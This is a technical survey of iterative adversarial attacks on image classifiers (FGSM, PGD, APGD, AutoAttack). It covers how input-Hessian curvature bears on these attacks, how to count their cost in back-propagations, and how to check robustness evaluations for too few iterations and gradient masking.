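# Iterative adversarial attacks that use approximate curvature to save back-propagations

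## Iterative attacks, gradients and curvature

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and return a score for each class. A change too faint for a person to notice can give a wrong class the highest score. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such a change, and researchers use attacks mainly to test classifiers. They train a classifier to withstand small changes, attack it, and count the images it still classifies correctly.

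Most strong attacks are iterative. Each step computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), then changes the image slightly. Each gradient requires one back-propagation, a backward pass through the network, so attacking thousands of images takes a lot of computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, study how to produce the strongest attack with a fixed amount of computation. Their method skips redundant work inside the network. Other methods estimate the curvature of the loss, meaning how the gradient changes from one point to the next, to try to reduce the number of gradients needed.

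### The attack problem

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let L(x) be the loss: a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of that probability. The attacker looks for a perturbation d, a list of changes to the pixel values, that solves

maximise L(x + d) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

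with every value of x + d still between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation limit, and it means nothing until someone says which norm ‖d‖ stands for. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so all the values may move by ε at once. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so a large change to one value leaves less for the rest. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set ε to 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet they use 4/255 in L-infinity. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not interchangeable: a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

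The attack maximises the loss as a proxy for misclassification, which is what the tester cares about. Misclassification is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, whereas the loss has a gradient everywhere that matters in practice. The setting is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can differentiate through them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training includes the same maximisation, because the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on freshly attacked images. An attack that needs less computation would therefore speed up both testing and training.

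### One step and many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved a simplified version of the problem. Near x, replace the loss by the straight-line approximation L(x) + g·d, where g is the gradient at x and g·d is the sum of the products of matching entries. Under an L-infinity limit each product is largest when the change to that pixel value is as big as the limit allows and has the same sign as the gradient entry. The solution is

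d = ε · sign(g),

the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one back-propagation. On the straight-line approximation the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and since that sum runs over thousands of inputs, many invisible changes can add up to a large one. The L2 version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs: d = ε · g/‖g‖₂.

For logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, FGSM is exact and no allowed perturbation does more damage. For deep networks, FGSM relies on a linear approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this approximation directly and reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network. It also reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so the approximation is worse in the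 direction FGSM takes.

The obvious repair is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and its update is

L-infinity: dₜ₊₁ = P(dₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

L2: dₜ₊₁ = P(dₜ + α · gₜ/‖gₜ‖₂)

where t counts the steps, gₜ is the gradient at x + dₜ, and α is the step size. P is the projection, which returns the nearest perturbation within the limit. In L-infinity it clips each entry of d to the range from −ε to ε; in L2 it leaves d alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise shrinks it to length ε. A further clip keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) PGD-20 means 20 such steps, at one back-propagation each.

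PGD usually starts from a random d₀ within the limit, because the loss has many local maxima and each run reaches at most one of them. A restart is another run from a new random point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. Even if correct, the conjecture doesn't cover how many steps an attack needs to reach such a maximum, which is what matters when only a few back-propagations are allowed.

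### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. For networks of practical size, testers instead run an attack and report the share of images still classified correctly afterwards. Papers usually use "robust accuracy" or "adversarial accuracy" for this measured share.

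A single successful perturbation proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack, as defined in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), means only that no adversarial example has been found yet. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack lowers the bound. The tester cannot tell in advance which images will need many steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of only three PGD steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network, yet they report that some images require thousands.

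The bound can be very loose. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. The gap was smaller for their PGD-trained model for handwritten digits, which scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

For some small networks, exact robustness can be computed and compared with the estimates that attacks give. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) tested a digit classifier that had been trained to be provably robust and whose exact robustness is 52.40%. PGD with five random starts gave an estimate of 54.96%, and a version with several repairs to the attack gave 54.09%, which is close but still 1.7 points too high.

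Published robust accuracies have often been too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two PGD variants with automatic step sizes. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack has since become the standard measure. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the L-infinity leaderboard scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Like any accuracy measured under attack, the 75.28% is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

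### What the Hessian adds

If the gradient were the same everywhere within the limit, one step would be enough. The shortfall of FGSM comes from the gradient changing along the way, and the next term of the Taylor expansion describes that change:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d + ½ d·Hd.

H is the input Hessian, a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column per pixel value. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along input i changes as input j changes. Multiplying H by a direction d gives a list with one entry per pixel value. This list approximates how much the gradient changes when the input moves from x to x + d, so the gradient at x + d is approximately g + Hd.

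A made-up loss over two pixels shows why this matters. Let g = (1, 0.2), let the only non-zero second derivative be 4, along the second pixel, and let the L2 limit be 0.5. The one-step L2 attack moves almost entirely along the first pixel, where the slope is steeper, and raises the loss by 0.53. The best perturbation is about (0.22, 0.45), mostly along the second pixel, and raises the loss by 0.71. PGD started from zero with a step size of 0.5 approaches this perturbation slowly, with total rises of 0.53, 0.57, 0.62, 0.66, 0.69 and 0.70 after each of the first six steps. Each new gradient gives the second pixel a little more weight, which turns the perturbation further towards it. An attacker who knew the second derivative at the start could have made this turn immediately.

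In this example, the second pixel is the direction of strongest curvature. For a real image, that direction is a pattern across all the pixels, given by the unit vector v that maximises v·Hv. To first order, moving along v changes the gradient only along v, so Hv = λv for some number λ. A direction with this property is an eigenvector of H, and its eigenvalue λ is the rate at which the slope along v changes. The loss bends sharply upwards along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is large and positive, and is nearly straight along one whose eigenvalue is near zero. The curvature term is the same for v and −v, so choosing between them requires the gradient.

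Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out what curvature does to the smallest successful perturbation. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the classifier errs, and that the quadratic approximation holds. Then the L2 length of that perturbation is at least

(‖g‖/λ) · (√(1 + 2λc/‖g‖²) − 1),

with λ the largest eigenvalue. Take ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1. On a nearly flat loss the attacker needs a length of at least 1; at λ = 4 the floor drops to 0.5. Strong upward curvature can thus put an adversarial example within a limit where the straight-line approximation predicts none.

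The same paper also measured curvature in a standard CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, before and after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. The fine-tuning lowered the curvature sharply, and the advantage of many steps over one shrank with it (ε is 4/255 in L-infinity):

| Network | Robust accuracy under FGSM | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.0% | 56.9% |

The pattern in the table matches what the expansion predicts, but fine-tuning changes more than curvature, so the table does not isolate the cause. The results also suggest that curvature estimates could help more on the original network than on the fine-tuned one. In the original network, the average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector was 0.43, an angle of about 65 degrees, so the gradient alone is a poor approximation of the most curved direction. After fine-tuning, the average cosine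 was 0.90, so the gradient is already much closer to that direction and a separate estimate can add much less.

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its class scores are exactly zero at almost every point. Over the distance an attack travels, the loss curves largely because the attack crosses from one linear piece to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared gradients a finite distance apart, and the useful Hessian for an attack likewise describes a neighbourhood of the image.

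### The size of the input Hessian

An attacker who knew H could use the quadratic approximation to plan a perturbation instead of discovering the curvature step by step. But H is large even for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs, so its Hessian has 3,072² entries, about 9.4 million. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, and its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries, which take up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Each Hessian also describes only one image at one point, so it is out of date once the attack has moved far enough.

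For the smaller image, the 9.4 million entries of H fit easily in memory but are hard to compute. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, call the full computation "computationally infeasible", but note that the product of H with one chosen direction takes about as much computation as a back-propagation and does not require computing H itself. Computing H one column at a time would take 3,072 such products for a single CIFAR-10 image, whereas PGD-20 uses 20 back-propagations.

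An attacker doesn't need most of those columns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues are large, so a few well-chosen products, or even rough estimates of them, may capture most of the curvature. But computing those estimates uses part of the attack's budget. Lee and Chandrakasan, for instance, use two extra back-propagations to estimate curvature before PGD begins, which leaves three for PGD if the budget is five. This raises the question of when estimating curvature saves more back-propagations than it uses.

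## Counting the cost of an attack in back-propagations

Back-propagations are a fairer measure of an attack's computation than iterations, which papers usually count. The two counts match for PGD, which computes one gradient per iteration, but an attack that estimates curvature may compute several gradients per iteration, or some before its first iteration. Counting back-propagations includes all of these, so a tester can weigh the gradients that the curvature estimate saves against those it uses. A tester who knows an attack's settings can work out how many back-propagations it needs before running it.

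### What one back-propagation involves

A forward pass sends the image through the network layer by layer, storing each layer's output, and ends with the class scores and the loss. A backward pass then starts from the loss and applies the chain rule to the stored outputs, layer by layer in reverse, to compute the gradient. Every back-propagation needs a forward pass at the same point first, so we count the computation for that forward pass as part of the back-propagation.

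Hou and colleagues estimate that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as one inference, which is a single forward pass. This corresponds to one forward and one backward pass per step, counting both as equal amounts of computation.

The steps of a run must be computed in order, because each step needs the gradient at the point the previous step reached. Images and restarts are independent of each other, so a graphics processor can work on hundreds of them in one batch. PGD-100 and five restarts of PGD-20 both use 100 back-propagations per image, but the five restarts can run side by side and finish in as little as a fifth of the time. Running restarts side by side saves time only while the processor has spare capacity. A tester with 10,000 images can usually fill the processor with images alone, and the running time then depends on the total number of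 back-propagations, regardless of how the attack divides them between steps and restarts.

### The pricing rule

The cost of an attack on one image, in back-propagations, is

R × (s + T × m),

less whatever the attack saves by stopping early. R is the number of runs, s is the number of gradients that each run needs before its first step, T is the number of steps, and m is the number of gradients per step. Papers that mention five restarts usually mean five runs in total, so R is 5. A random starting point needs no gradient, so s is 0 for ordinary PGD.

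| Attack | Runs (R) | Start-up gradients (s) | Steps (T) | Gradients per step (m) | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD-20 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| PGD-100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| PGD-9, five restarts | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 45 |
| PGD-7 with a two-gradient start | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

PGD-7 with a two-gradient start uses as many back-propagations as a single run of PGD-9, so it should be compared with PGD-9. Compared with plain PGD-7, it would have two extra gradients, which might account for some of its advantage. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore compare their curvature-based starts with PGD at equal numbers of back-propagations. Five restarts of their kind of attack would take 45 back-propagations at this length, the same as five restarts of PGD-9. However, one of the two start-up gradients in their finite-difference method is the gradient at the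 original image, which is the same in every run. Storing it reduces the total to 1 + 5 × (1 + 7) = 41.

The factor m is the main reason iteration counts are misleading. Some defences add randomness to the classifier, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Croce and Hein attack these defences by averaging 20 gradients at every step, so their 100 iterations require 2,000 back-propagations. They also use an attack called FAB, which in its original form needs the gradient of every class score at each step. The number of back-propagations per step therefore grows with the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

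### Stopping on success

The rule gives the maximum number of back-propagations, since an attack can skip images that the network already misclassifies and can stop working on an image once it has fooled the network. Checking for success takes little extra computation, because the forward pass at each step already gives the predicted class, and only the final point needs an additional one. Yet Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD implementations in three common libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) run all T steps on every image without checking for success along the way. They also observed that a successful attack often needs fewer than ten steps.

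Suppose the network gets 13 of every 100 test images wrong before the attack, and PGD-100 fools it on another 42 after an average of ten steps. The remaining 45 images use all 100 steps. The total is 42 × 10 + 45 × 100 = 4,920 back-propagations, or about 49 per test image instead of 100. The proportions are close to those Croce and Hein measured for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but the average of ten steps is an assumption. Nearly all of the 4,920 back-propagations are for images on which the attack fails. The saving would be far larger on an undefended network, where the attack fools almost every image within a few steps.

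Restarts benefit too, because a second run only has to attack the images that survived the first. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) timed a 100-step attack on a robust network at 6 minutes 45 seconds for one run and 22 minutes 6 seconds for five, or 3.3 times as long. That ratio is plausible given Croce and Hein's figures for the same defence, which classified 84.36% of clean images correctly, and 50.12% after one run of a similar attack. If each of the other four runs attacked only the images that survived the first, all five would take about 3.4 times as long as the first alone.

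The number of back-propagations saved can't be known in advance, because it depends on how fragile the network is. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore plan for the maximum number the attack can use. The average number used is also a poor basis for comparing networks, because the same attack with the same settings will use fewer back-propagations on the weaker one.

### APGD and AutoAttack

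A cheap attack needs something to measure it against. Two common choices are APGD and AutoAttack, both from Croce and Hein.

APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and its success depends heavily on the tester's choice. APGD begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range in L-infinity. At each step it computes the point z that an ordinary PGD step would reach, then mixes in some of the previous movement:

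xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + 0.75 (z − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)),

where xₜ is the attacked image after t steps and P is again the projection.

APGD checks at fixed checkpoints whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size was not changed at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found has not increased since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. These checks use loss values that the forward passes already compute, so APGD still needs one back-propagation per step.

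The checkpoints depend on the planned number of steps, so the tester has to fix that number beforehand. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher loss by the end. Stopping a 100-step run after 20 steps should therefore give a weaker attack than running APGD planned for 20 steps, even though both use 20 back-propagations. The name APGD also doesn't specify the number of back-propagations, since the version in AutoAttack takes 100 steps, while the default in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, is 10.

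Published results differ on whether APGD is stronger than PGD for the same number of back-propagations. Croce and Hein found that, with cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. Doldo and colleagues report that APGD often performs about as well as PGD with a fixed step size, or worse.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

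1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss makes one run of 100 steps.
2. Targeted APGD makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Its loss is the target class's score minus the correct class's, divided by a measure of the spread among the top scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged. Cross-entropy lacks that property, and its gradient can vanish when the network is very confident.
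3. Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that carries the image across the boundary into a target class. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps, and by fixing the target it avoids computing a gradient for every class.
4. Square Attack changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients at all, only up to 5,000 forward passes, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the other three.

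An image that survives everything costs 100 + 900 + 900 + 0 = 1,900 back-propagations, or 95 times as many as PGD-20.

Measured counts agree well with this figure. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports AutoAttack's passes on dozens of defended networks. For one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, AutoAttack used 10.4 million backward passes over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network still classified 5,308 of the images (53.08%) correctly after the attack, and at 1,900 passes each, these account for 10.1 million. The remaining passes were spent on images that AutoAttack successfully attacked.

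Some evaluations use far more back-propagations. Croce and Hein mention a published one that used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 back-propagations per surviving image, and found a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84% with about a nineteenth as many back-propagations. Because the results are so close, this is a good reason to use AutoAttack as a full attack.

For many networks, though, half of those 1,900 back-propagations achieve almost nothing. In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) switched on the components one at a time, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives their L-infinity results for a large adversarially trained network, with the maximum number of forward passes and back-propagations per image. The number of forward passes for FAB is an estimate from Liu and colleagues' counts.

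| Component | Back-propagations | Forward passes | Share of running time | Success rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 3% | 28.6% |
| Targeted APGD | 900 | 900 | 20% | 32.2% |
| Targeted FAB | 900 | about 1,800 | 29% | 32.2% |
| Square Attack | 0 | 5,000 | 49% | 32.2% |

The two APGD attacks produced all the successes here in less than a quarter of the time. But on a network whose defence masks its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. A tester who drops the last two components to save time is assuming that the network's gradients are reliable.

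### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the attack runs on every training image in every pass through the data. Hou and colleagues estimate that training with PGD-10 takes around ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Counting back-propagations gives a similar figure. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass per image, and PGD-10 adds ten more pairs to produce the attacked image, for a total of eleven. The ratio in running time can be somewhat lower, because only the pair that updates the weights has to compute weight gradients.

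PGD-10 remains a common setting. *SORA* (2026) uses PGD-10 and PGD-2 to generate training examples. Training with PGD-2 takes much less computation than training with PGD-10, but by the same count it takes about three times as much as usual.

Hou and colleagues train for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attack steps of PGD-10 training therefore take 100 million back-propagations, about ten times what AutoAttack needed to evaluate the TRADES network. Cutting the training attack from ten steps to nine would save roughly as many back-propagations as one AutoAttack evaluation uses. A curvature estimate that replaced several steps with one or two extra gradients would therefore help most in training, provided that the new attack produced equally useful examples.

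### Costs outside the count

Counting only back-propagations leaves out the time spent on forward passes. Square Attack is the most obvious example, because it uses only forward passes, yet it took nearly half of AutoAttack's running time in Melis and colleagues' test. A rough comparison of its time per pass with that of APGD, which uses equal numbers of forward and backward passes, suggests that a backward pass took about 1.2 times as long as a forward one. Two attacks with the same number of back-propagations can therefore differ a good deal in running time if one of them makes many extra forward passes.

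This matters for curvature methods because classical optimisers often choose the step length by line search, which tries several lengths and compares the losses. Each trial needs a forward pass but no back-propagation. Yamamura and colleagues left line search out of their attack because forward passes take too long, and used APGD's step-size schedule instead.

The choice of unit can also change the reported speedup. Liu and colleagues describe their attack, Adaptive Auto Attack, as ten times faster than AutoAttack. That figure is for forward passes, which fall by a factor of 10.4 on average, while backward passes fall by a factor of 5.4.

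Memory is a separate constraint. A backward pass needs the stored layer outputs for every image in the batch, so running five restarts in parallel takes about five times the memory of running one. Computing an exact Hessian-vector product takes more memory than computing a gradient, because the software has to record the first backward pass and then differentiate through it. Counting this as one back-propagation would understate the computation and memory it needs. A finite difference needs no such record because it uses only ordinary gradients.

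Counting whole passes also doesn't work for attacks that recompute only part of the network. Hou and colleagues measure the cost of Spiking-PGD as a percentage of the operations in a full PGD-20, because the attack reuses the outputs of layers that have barely changed since the previous step.

Work outside the network usually takes little time by comparison. Yamamura and colleagues' attack does extra arithmetic at each step to combine the current gradient with earlier ones, but a 100-step run took only 3% longer than APGD. Moving data can add more time. Doldo and colleagues stop PGD when it revisits an earlier point, and their first check for this was slow because it copied every perturbation from the GPU to the CPU, a delay that a count of back-propagations would not include.

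## Finding out whether an attack has too few iterations

A curvature estimate is only worth computing if the attack has too few iterations. Attacks also fail for other reasons, such as a wrong gradient, which makes any curvature estimate computed from it wrong too. A tester can usually tell these cases apart on a small sample of images, starting with a plot of robust accuracy against the number of iterations.

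### Plotting robust accuracy against steps

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting an attack's success rate against its number of iterations and checking that doubling the iterations does not raise the success rate. With a fixed step size, one long run of PGD gives the whole plot. The tester records the first iteration at which the network misclassifies each image, and the robust accuracy after n iterations is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly at every iteration up to n. APGD needs a separate run for each planned number of iterations.

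Both axes should be logarithmic. On linear axes, a fall in accuracy from 2% to 0.1% is hardly visible, although it means the attack has fooled 95% of the remaining images. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, and with 1,000 images the lowest accuracy above zero is 0.1%.

Average loss is a poor substitute for accuracy on this plot. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran PGD-20 on networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. Two adversarially trained networks had similar average-loss curves despite substantially different robust accuracies, and the number of steps to the first failure separated them more clearly. The experiment used only one small architecture, but counting steps to the first failure takes no extra computation.

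The step size and the point the software returns can both distort the plot. Five L-infinity steps of ε/10, for example, can't get from the original image to the edge of the allowed range. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and number of steps differ substantially between defences, so a second step size is worth trying. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that PGD in four common libraries returned the last point of a run even if an earlier point had fooled the network. On one defence, this hid successful attacks on 23% of the images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still lists unverified implementations and uneven computational budgets among the causes of unreliable robustness claims, and offers a benchmark that ranks attack implementations under equal conditions.

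### A network that only looked robust to short attacks

The clearest example is in a preprint by Lee and Chandrakasan, who trained a WideResNet-28, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They normally kept the penalty's strength at 0.0005, but here they started it at 0.0001 and multiplied it by ten every 40 epochs, so it reached 0.01 by the end of the 100 epochs. They raised it gradually because a penalty that large early on led to poor training.

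They then attacked this network and an unregularised one with PGD, using an L2 limit of 0.5. After five steps, robust accuracy was 7.11% with the growing weight decay and 0.12% without regularisation. After 100 steps, the regularised network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, and it no longer had an advantage over the unregularised one.

A tester who stopped at five steps would rank the weight-decay network well ahead, with about 711 of the 10,000 test images surviving, compared with 12 for the other network. The clean accuracies were almost equal (91.52% and 91.65%), so they wouldn't raise suspicion, and the tester might recommend strong weight decay as an easy defence. But at least 700 of those 711 images had adversarial examples within the limit that PGD hadn't found yet. Between 5 and 100 steps, each doubling of the number of steps removed, on average, more than 60% of the remaining images.

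Finding this out would have taken little compute. In a random sample of 200 test images, about 14 should survive five steps. Running all 200 for five steps and only the survivors for another 95 takes at most 200 × 5 + 14 × 95 = 2,330 back-propagations, less than 5% of the 50,000 that PGD-5 uses for the full test set.

Lee and Chandrakasan don't explain why the growing weight decay has this effect. But they noticed that PGD succeeded from the random starts where the loss and the gradient grew faster with each step, which suggested starting where the curvature is high. Such starts lowered this network's robust accuracy at the same number of back-propagations.

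Attacks with too few iterations have made some published defences look more robust than they are. Pintor and colleagues re-tested an ensemble of networks that its inventors had evaluated with ten steps of PGD. On 100 images, its robust accuracy fell from 48% at ten steps to 0% at 100 steps. *TRS* (2021) likewise reports that two ensemble defences scored much lower under many iterations than in their original papers.

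Adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar class scores to an image and its attacked version, is a less clear example. Its inventors claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class, with ε at 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, measured 0.6% using up to 1,000 steps. With the inventors' own code, going from 20 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. However, the inventors said that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

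### Testing convergence image by image

Pintor and colleagues also propose a check for single images. It tracks the highest loss found so far at each step and computes what share of its total rise came in the last ten steps. If the share is 1% or more, the attack has not converged on that image. The window has to be much shorter than the run, because in a ten-step attack it covers every step and the check flags any image whose loss rose at all.

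For L-infinity PGD with a fixed step size, returning to an earlier point proves that more iterations can't help. Each step moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, apart from clipping, so the attack can land on exactly the same point again, and it then repeats the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues looked for such cycles on 12 defended networks, with a cap of 1,000 steps. On eight of the networks, the median surviving image was in a cycle within 33 to 88 steps. On the other four, the median was between 442 steps and the cap. A cycle only rules out success from that start with that step size. Checking for cycles is also of little use for L2 attacks, such as the one in the weight-decay case, because their steps depend on the exact gradient values and hardly ever repeat.

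### Flat curves and gradient masking

A curve that has stopped falling shows that more steps of the same attack would achieve little. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) gives an example for a CIFAR-10 network whose training penalised large class scores:

| PGD steps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 49.73% | 45.33% | 42.36% | 41.58% | 40.94% |

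Twenty steps were too few here, but beyond 100 the curve is nearly flat. Even so, the network may be less robust than the figure of about 41% suggests. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) had already found that this kind of training distorts the loss surface and makes adversarial examples hard to find without providing actual robustness. It recommends searching over PGD's settings and using many restarts.

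In gradient masking, the gradient misleads the attack, so a fragile network looks robust. One sign is that an attacker with less information does better. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a small unregularised network with FGSM and measured a robust accuracy of 14.04%. FGSM examples made on a different network, without the target's gradients, lowered it to 13.22%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends looking for the same sign with gradient-free attacks and comparing the results image by image, since averages can hide it.

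Another test is to raise ε far above the limit of interest. If the allowed range is large enough to include images of other classes, adversarial examples certainly exist, so any failure must be due to the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) used 400-step PGD with a large ε on defences that compress the image first. All but one of the defences collapsed, and the paper attributes the exception's apparent robustness to gradient masking. Pintor and colleagues removed the limit altogether for six published defences and found that the attack still failed on between 20% and 100% of the images tried, so even respected robustness figures may be too high.

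*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) combines four checks for too few iterations. PGD with a very large ε must succeed, a gradient-free attack must not beat PGD, PGD must beat random noise, and the loss must not fall as ε grows. All 50 configurations passed, but each check used a single image. The last check could hardly fail, because a perturbation found at a small ε also counted at every larger one. In separate runs for each ε, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 cases.

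A tester can also check the gradient directly by comparing the slope it gives along a random direction with the slope measured from two forward passes. *DRIFT* (2025) did this for an ImageNet defence and reports typical mismatches of 0.001 to 0.01, with a median gradient length of 1.67. With about 150,000 pixel values, a gradient of that length has a typical slope of 0.004 along a random direction. If the mismatches are absolute differences, they are therefore similar in size to the slopes being checked. Measuring along the gradient itself, where the slope is largest, would be a better test.

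According to a review in *Auto-ART* (2026), no single procedure covers every kind of masking, and the problem is still evolving. Two kinds matter most for ordinary classifiers, and both have simple remedies.

### Loss near zero

Let z be the list of class scores, or logits, and let y be the correct class. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

L = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y))

∇L = Σ pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y),

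where both sums run over the wrong classes and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits. If it is 18.73 in favour of the correct class, the runner-up has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹, and the gradient is tiny.

In exact arithmetic this would not matter, because PGD uses only the gradient's signs or direction. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, 1 + 7 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that should push the correct class's score down. The rest of the gradient can point in a useless direction, and at larger margins it also vanishes. The rounding starts at a margin of about 16.6.

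Lee and Chandrakasan found this pattern in their small network. The images on which FGSM failed had an average margin of 18.73 and an average gradient length of 0.034, compared with 7.20 and 2.07 for the images on which it succeeded. A large margin is not evidence of robustness, because multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing the predicted classes, and therefore without changing the adversarial examples.

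Their remedy is to target the second most likely class by lowering −log p₂, where p₂ is that class's probability. When the network is confident, this loss is approximately the margin, and its gradient is approximately ∇(z_y − z₂), with a factor of about 1 in place of 7 × 10⁻⁹. Misclassification into any class still counts as a success.

On the small network, with an L2 limit of 1, plain PGD left a robust accuracy of 3.82%. Targeting the least likely class lowered this to 1.39%, targeting a random class to 0.25%, and targeting the runner-up to 0.03%. Dividing all the logits by ten before computing the loss lowered it to 0.11%. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, refine this rescaling by multiplying the logits by t and dividing them by the current margin, which adapts the correction to each image at each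 step. They choose t to minimise the worst-case relative rounding error, and for two classes the best t is about 1.28.

Zero gradients also occur in networks that weren't designed as defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in classifiers for marks on voting ballots, which often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. A modified version of the scaled loss in AutoAttack's targeted APGD solved the problem. But scaled losses can also fail. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence whose class scores were often almost equal, which made the loss's denominator extremely small. Robust accuracy under APGD was 20% with the scaled loss but only 2% with cross-entropy.

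### Units that switch on and off

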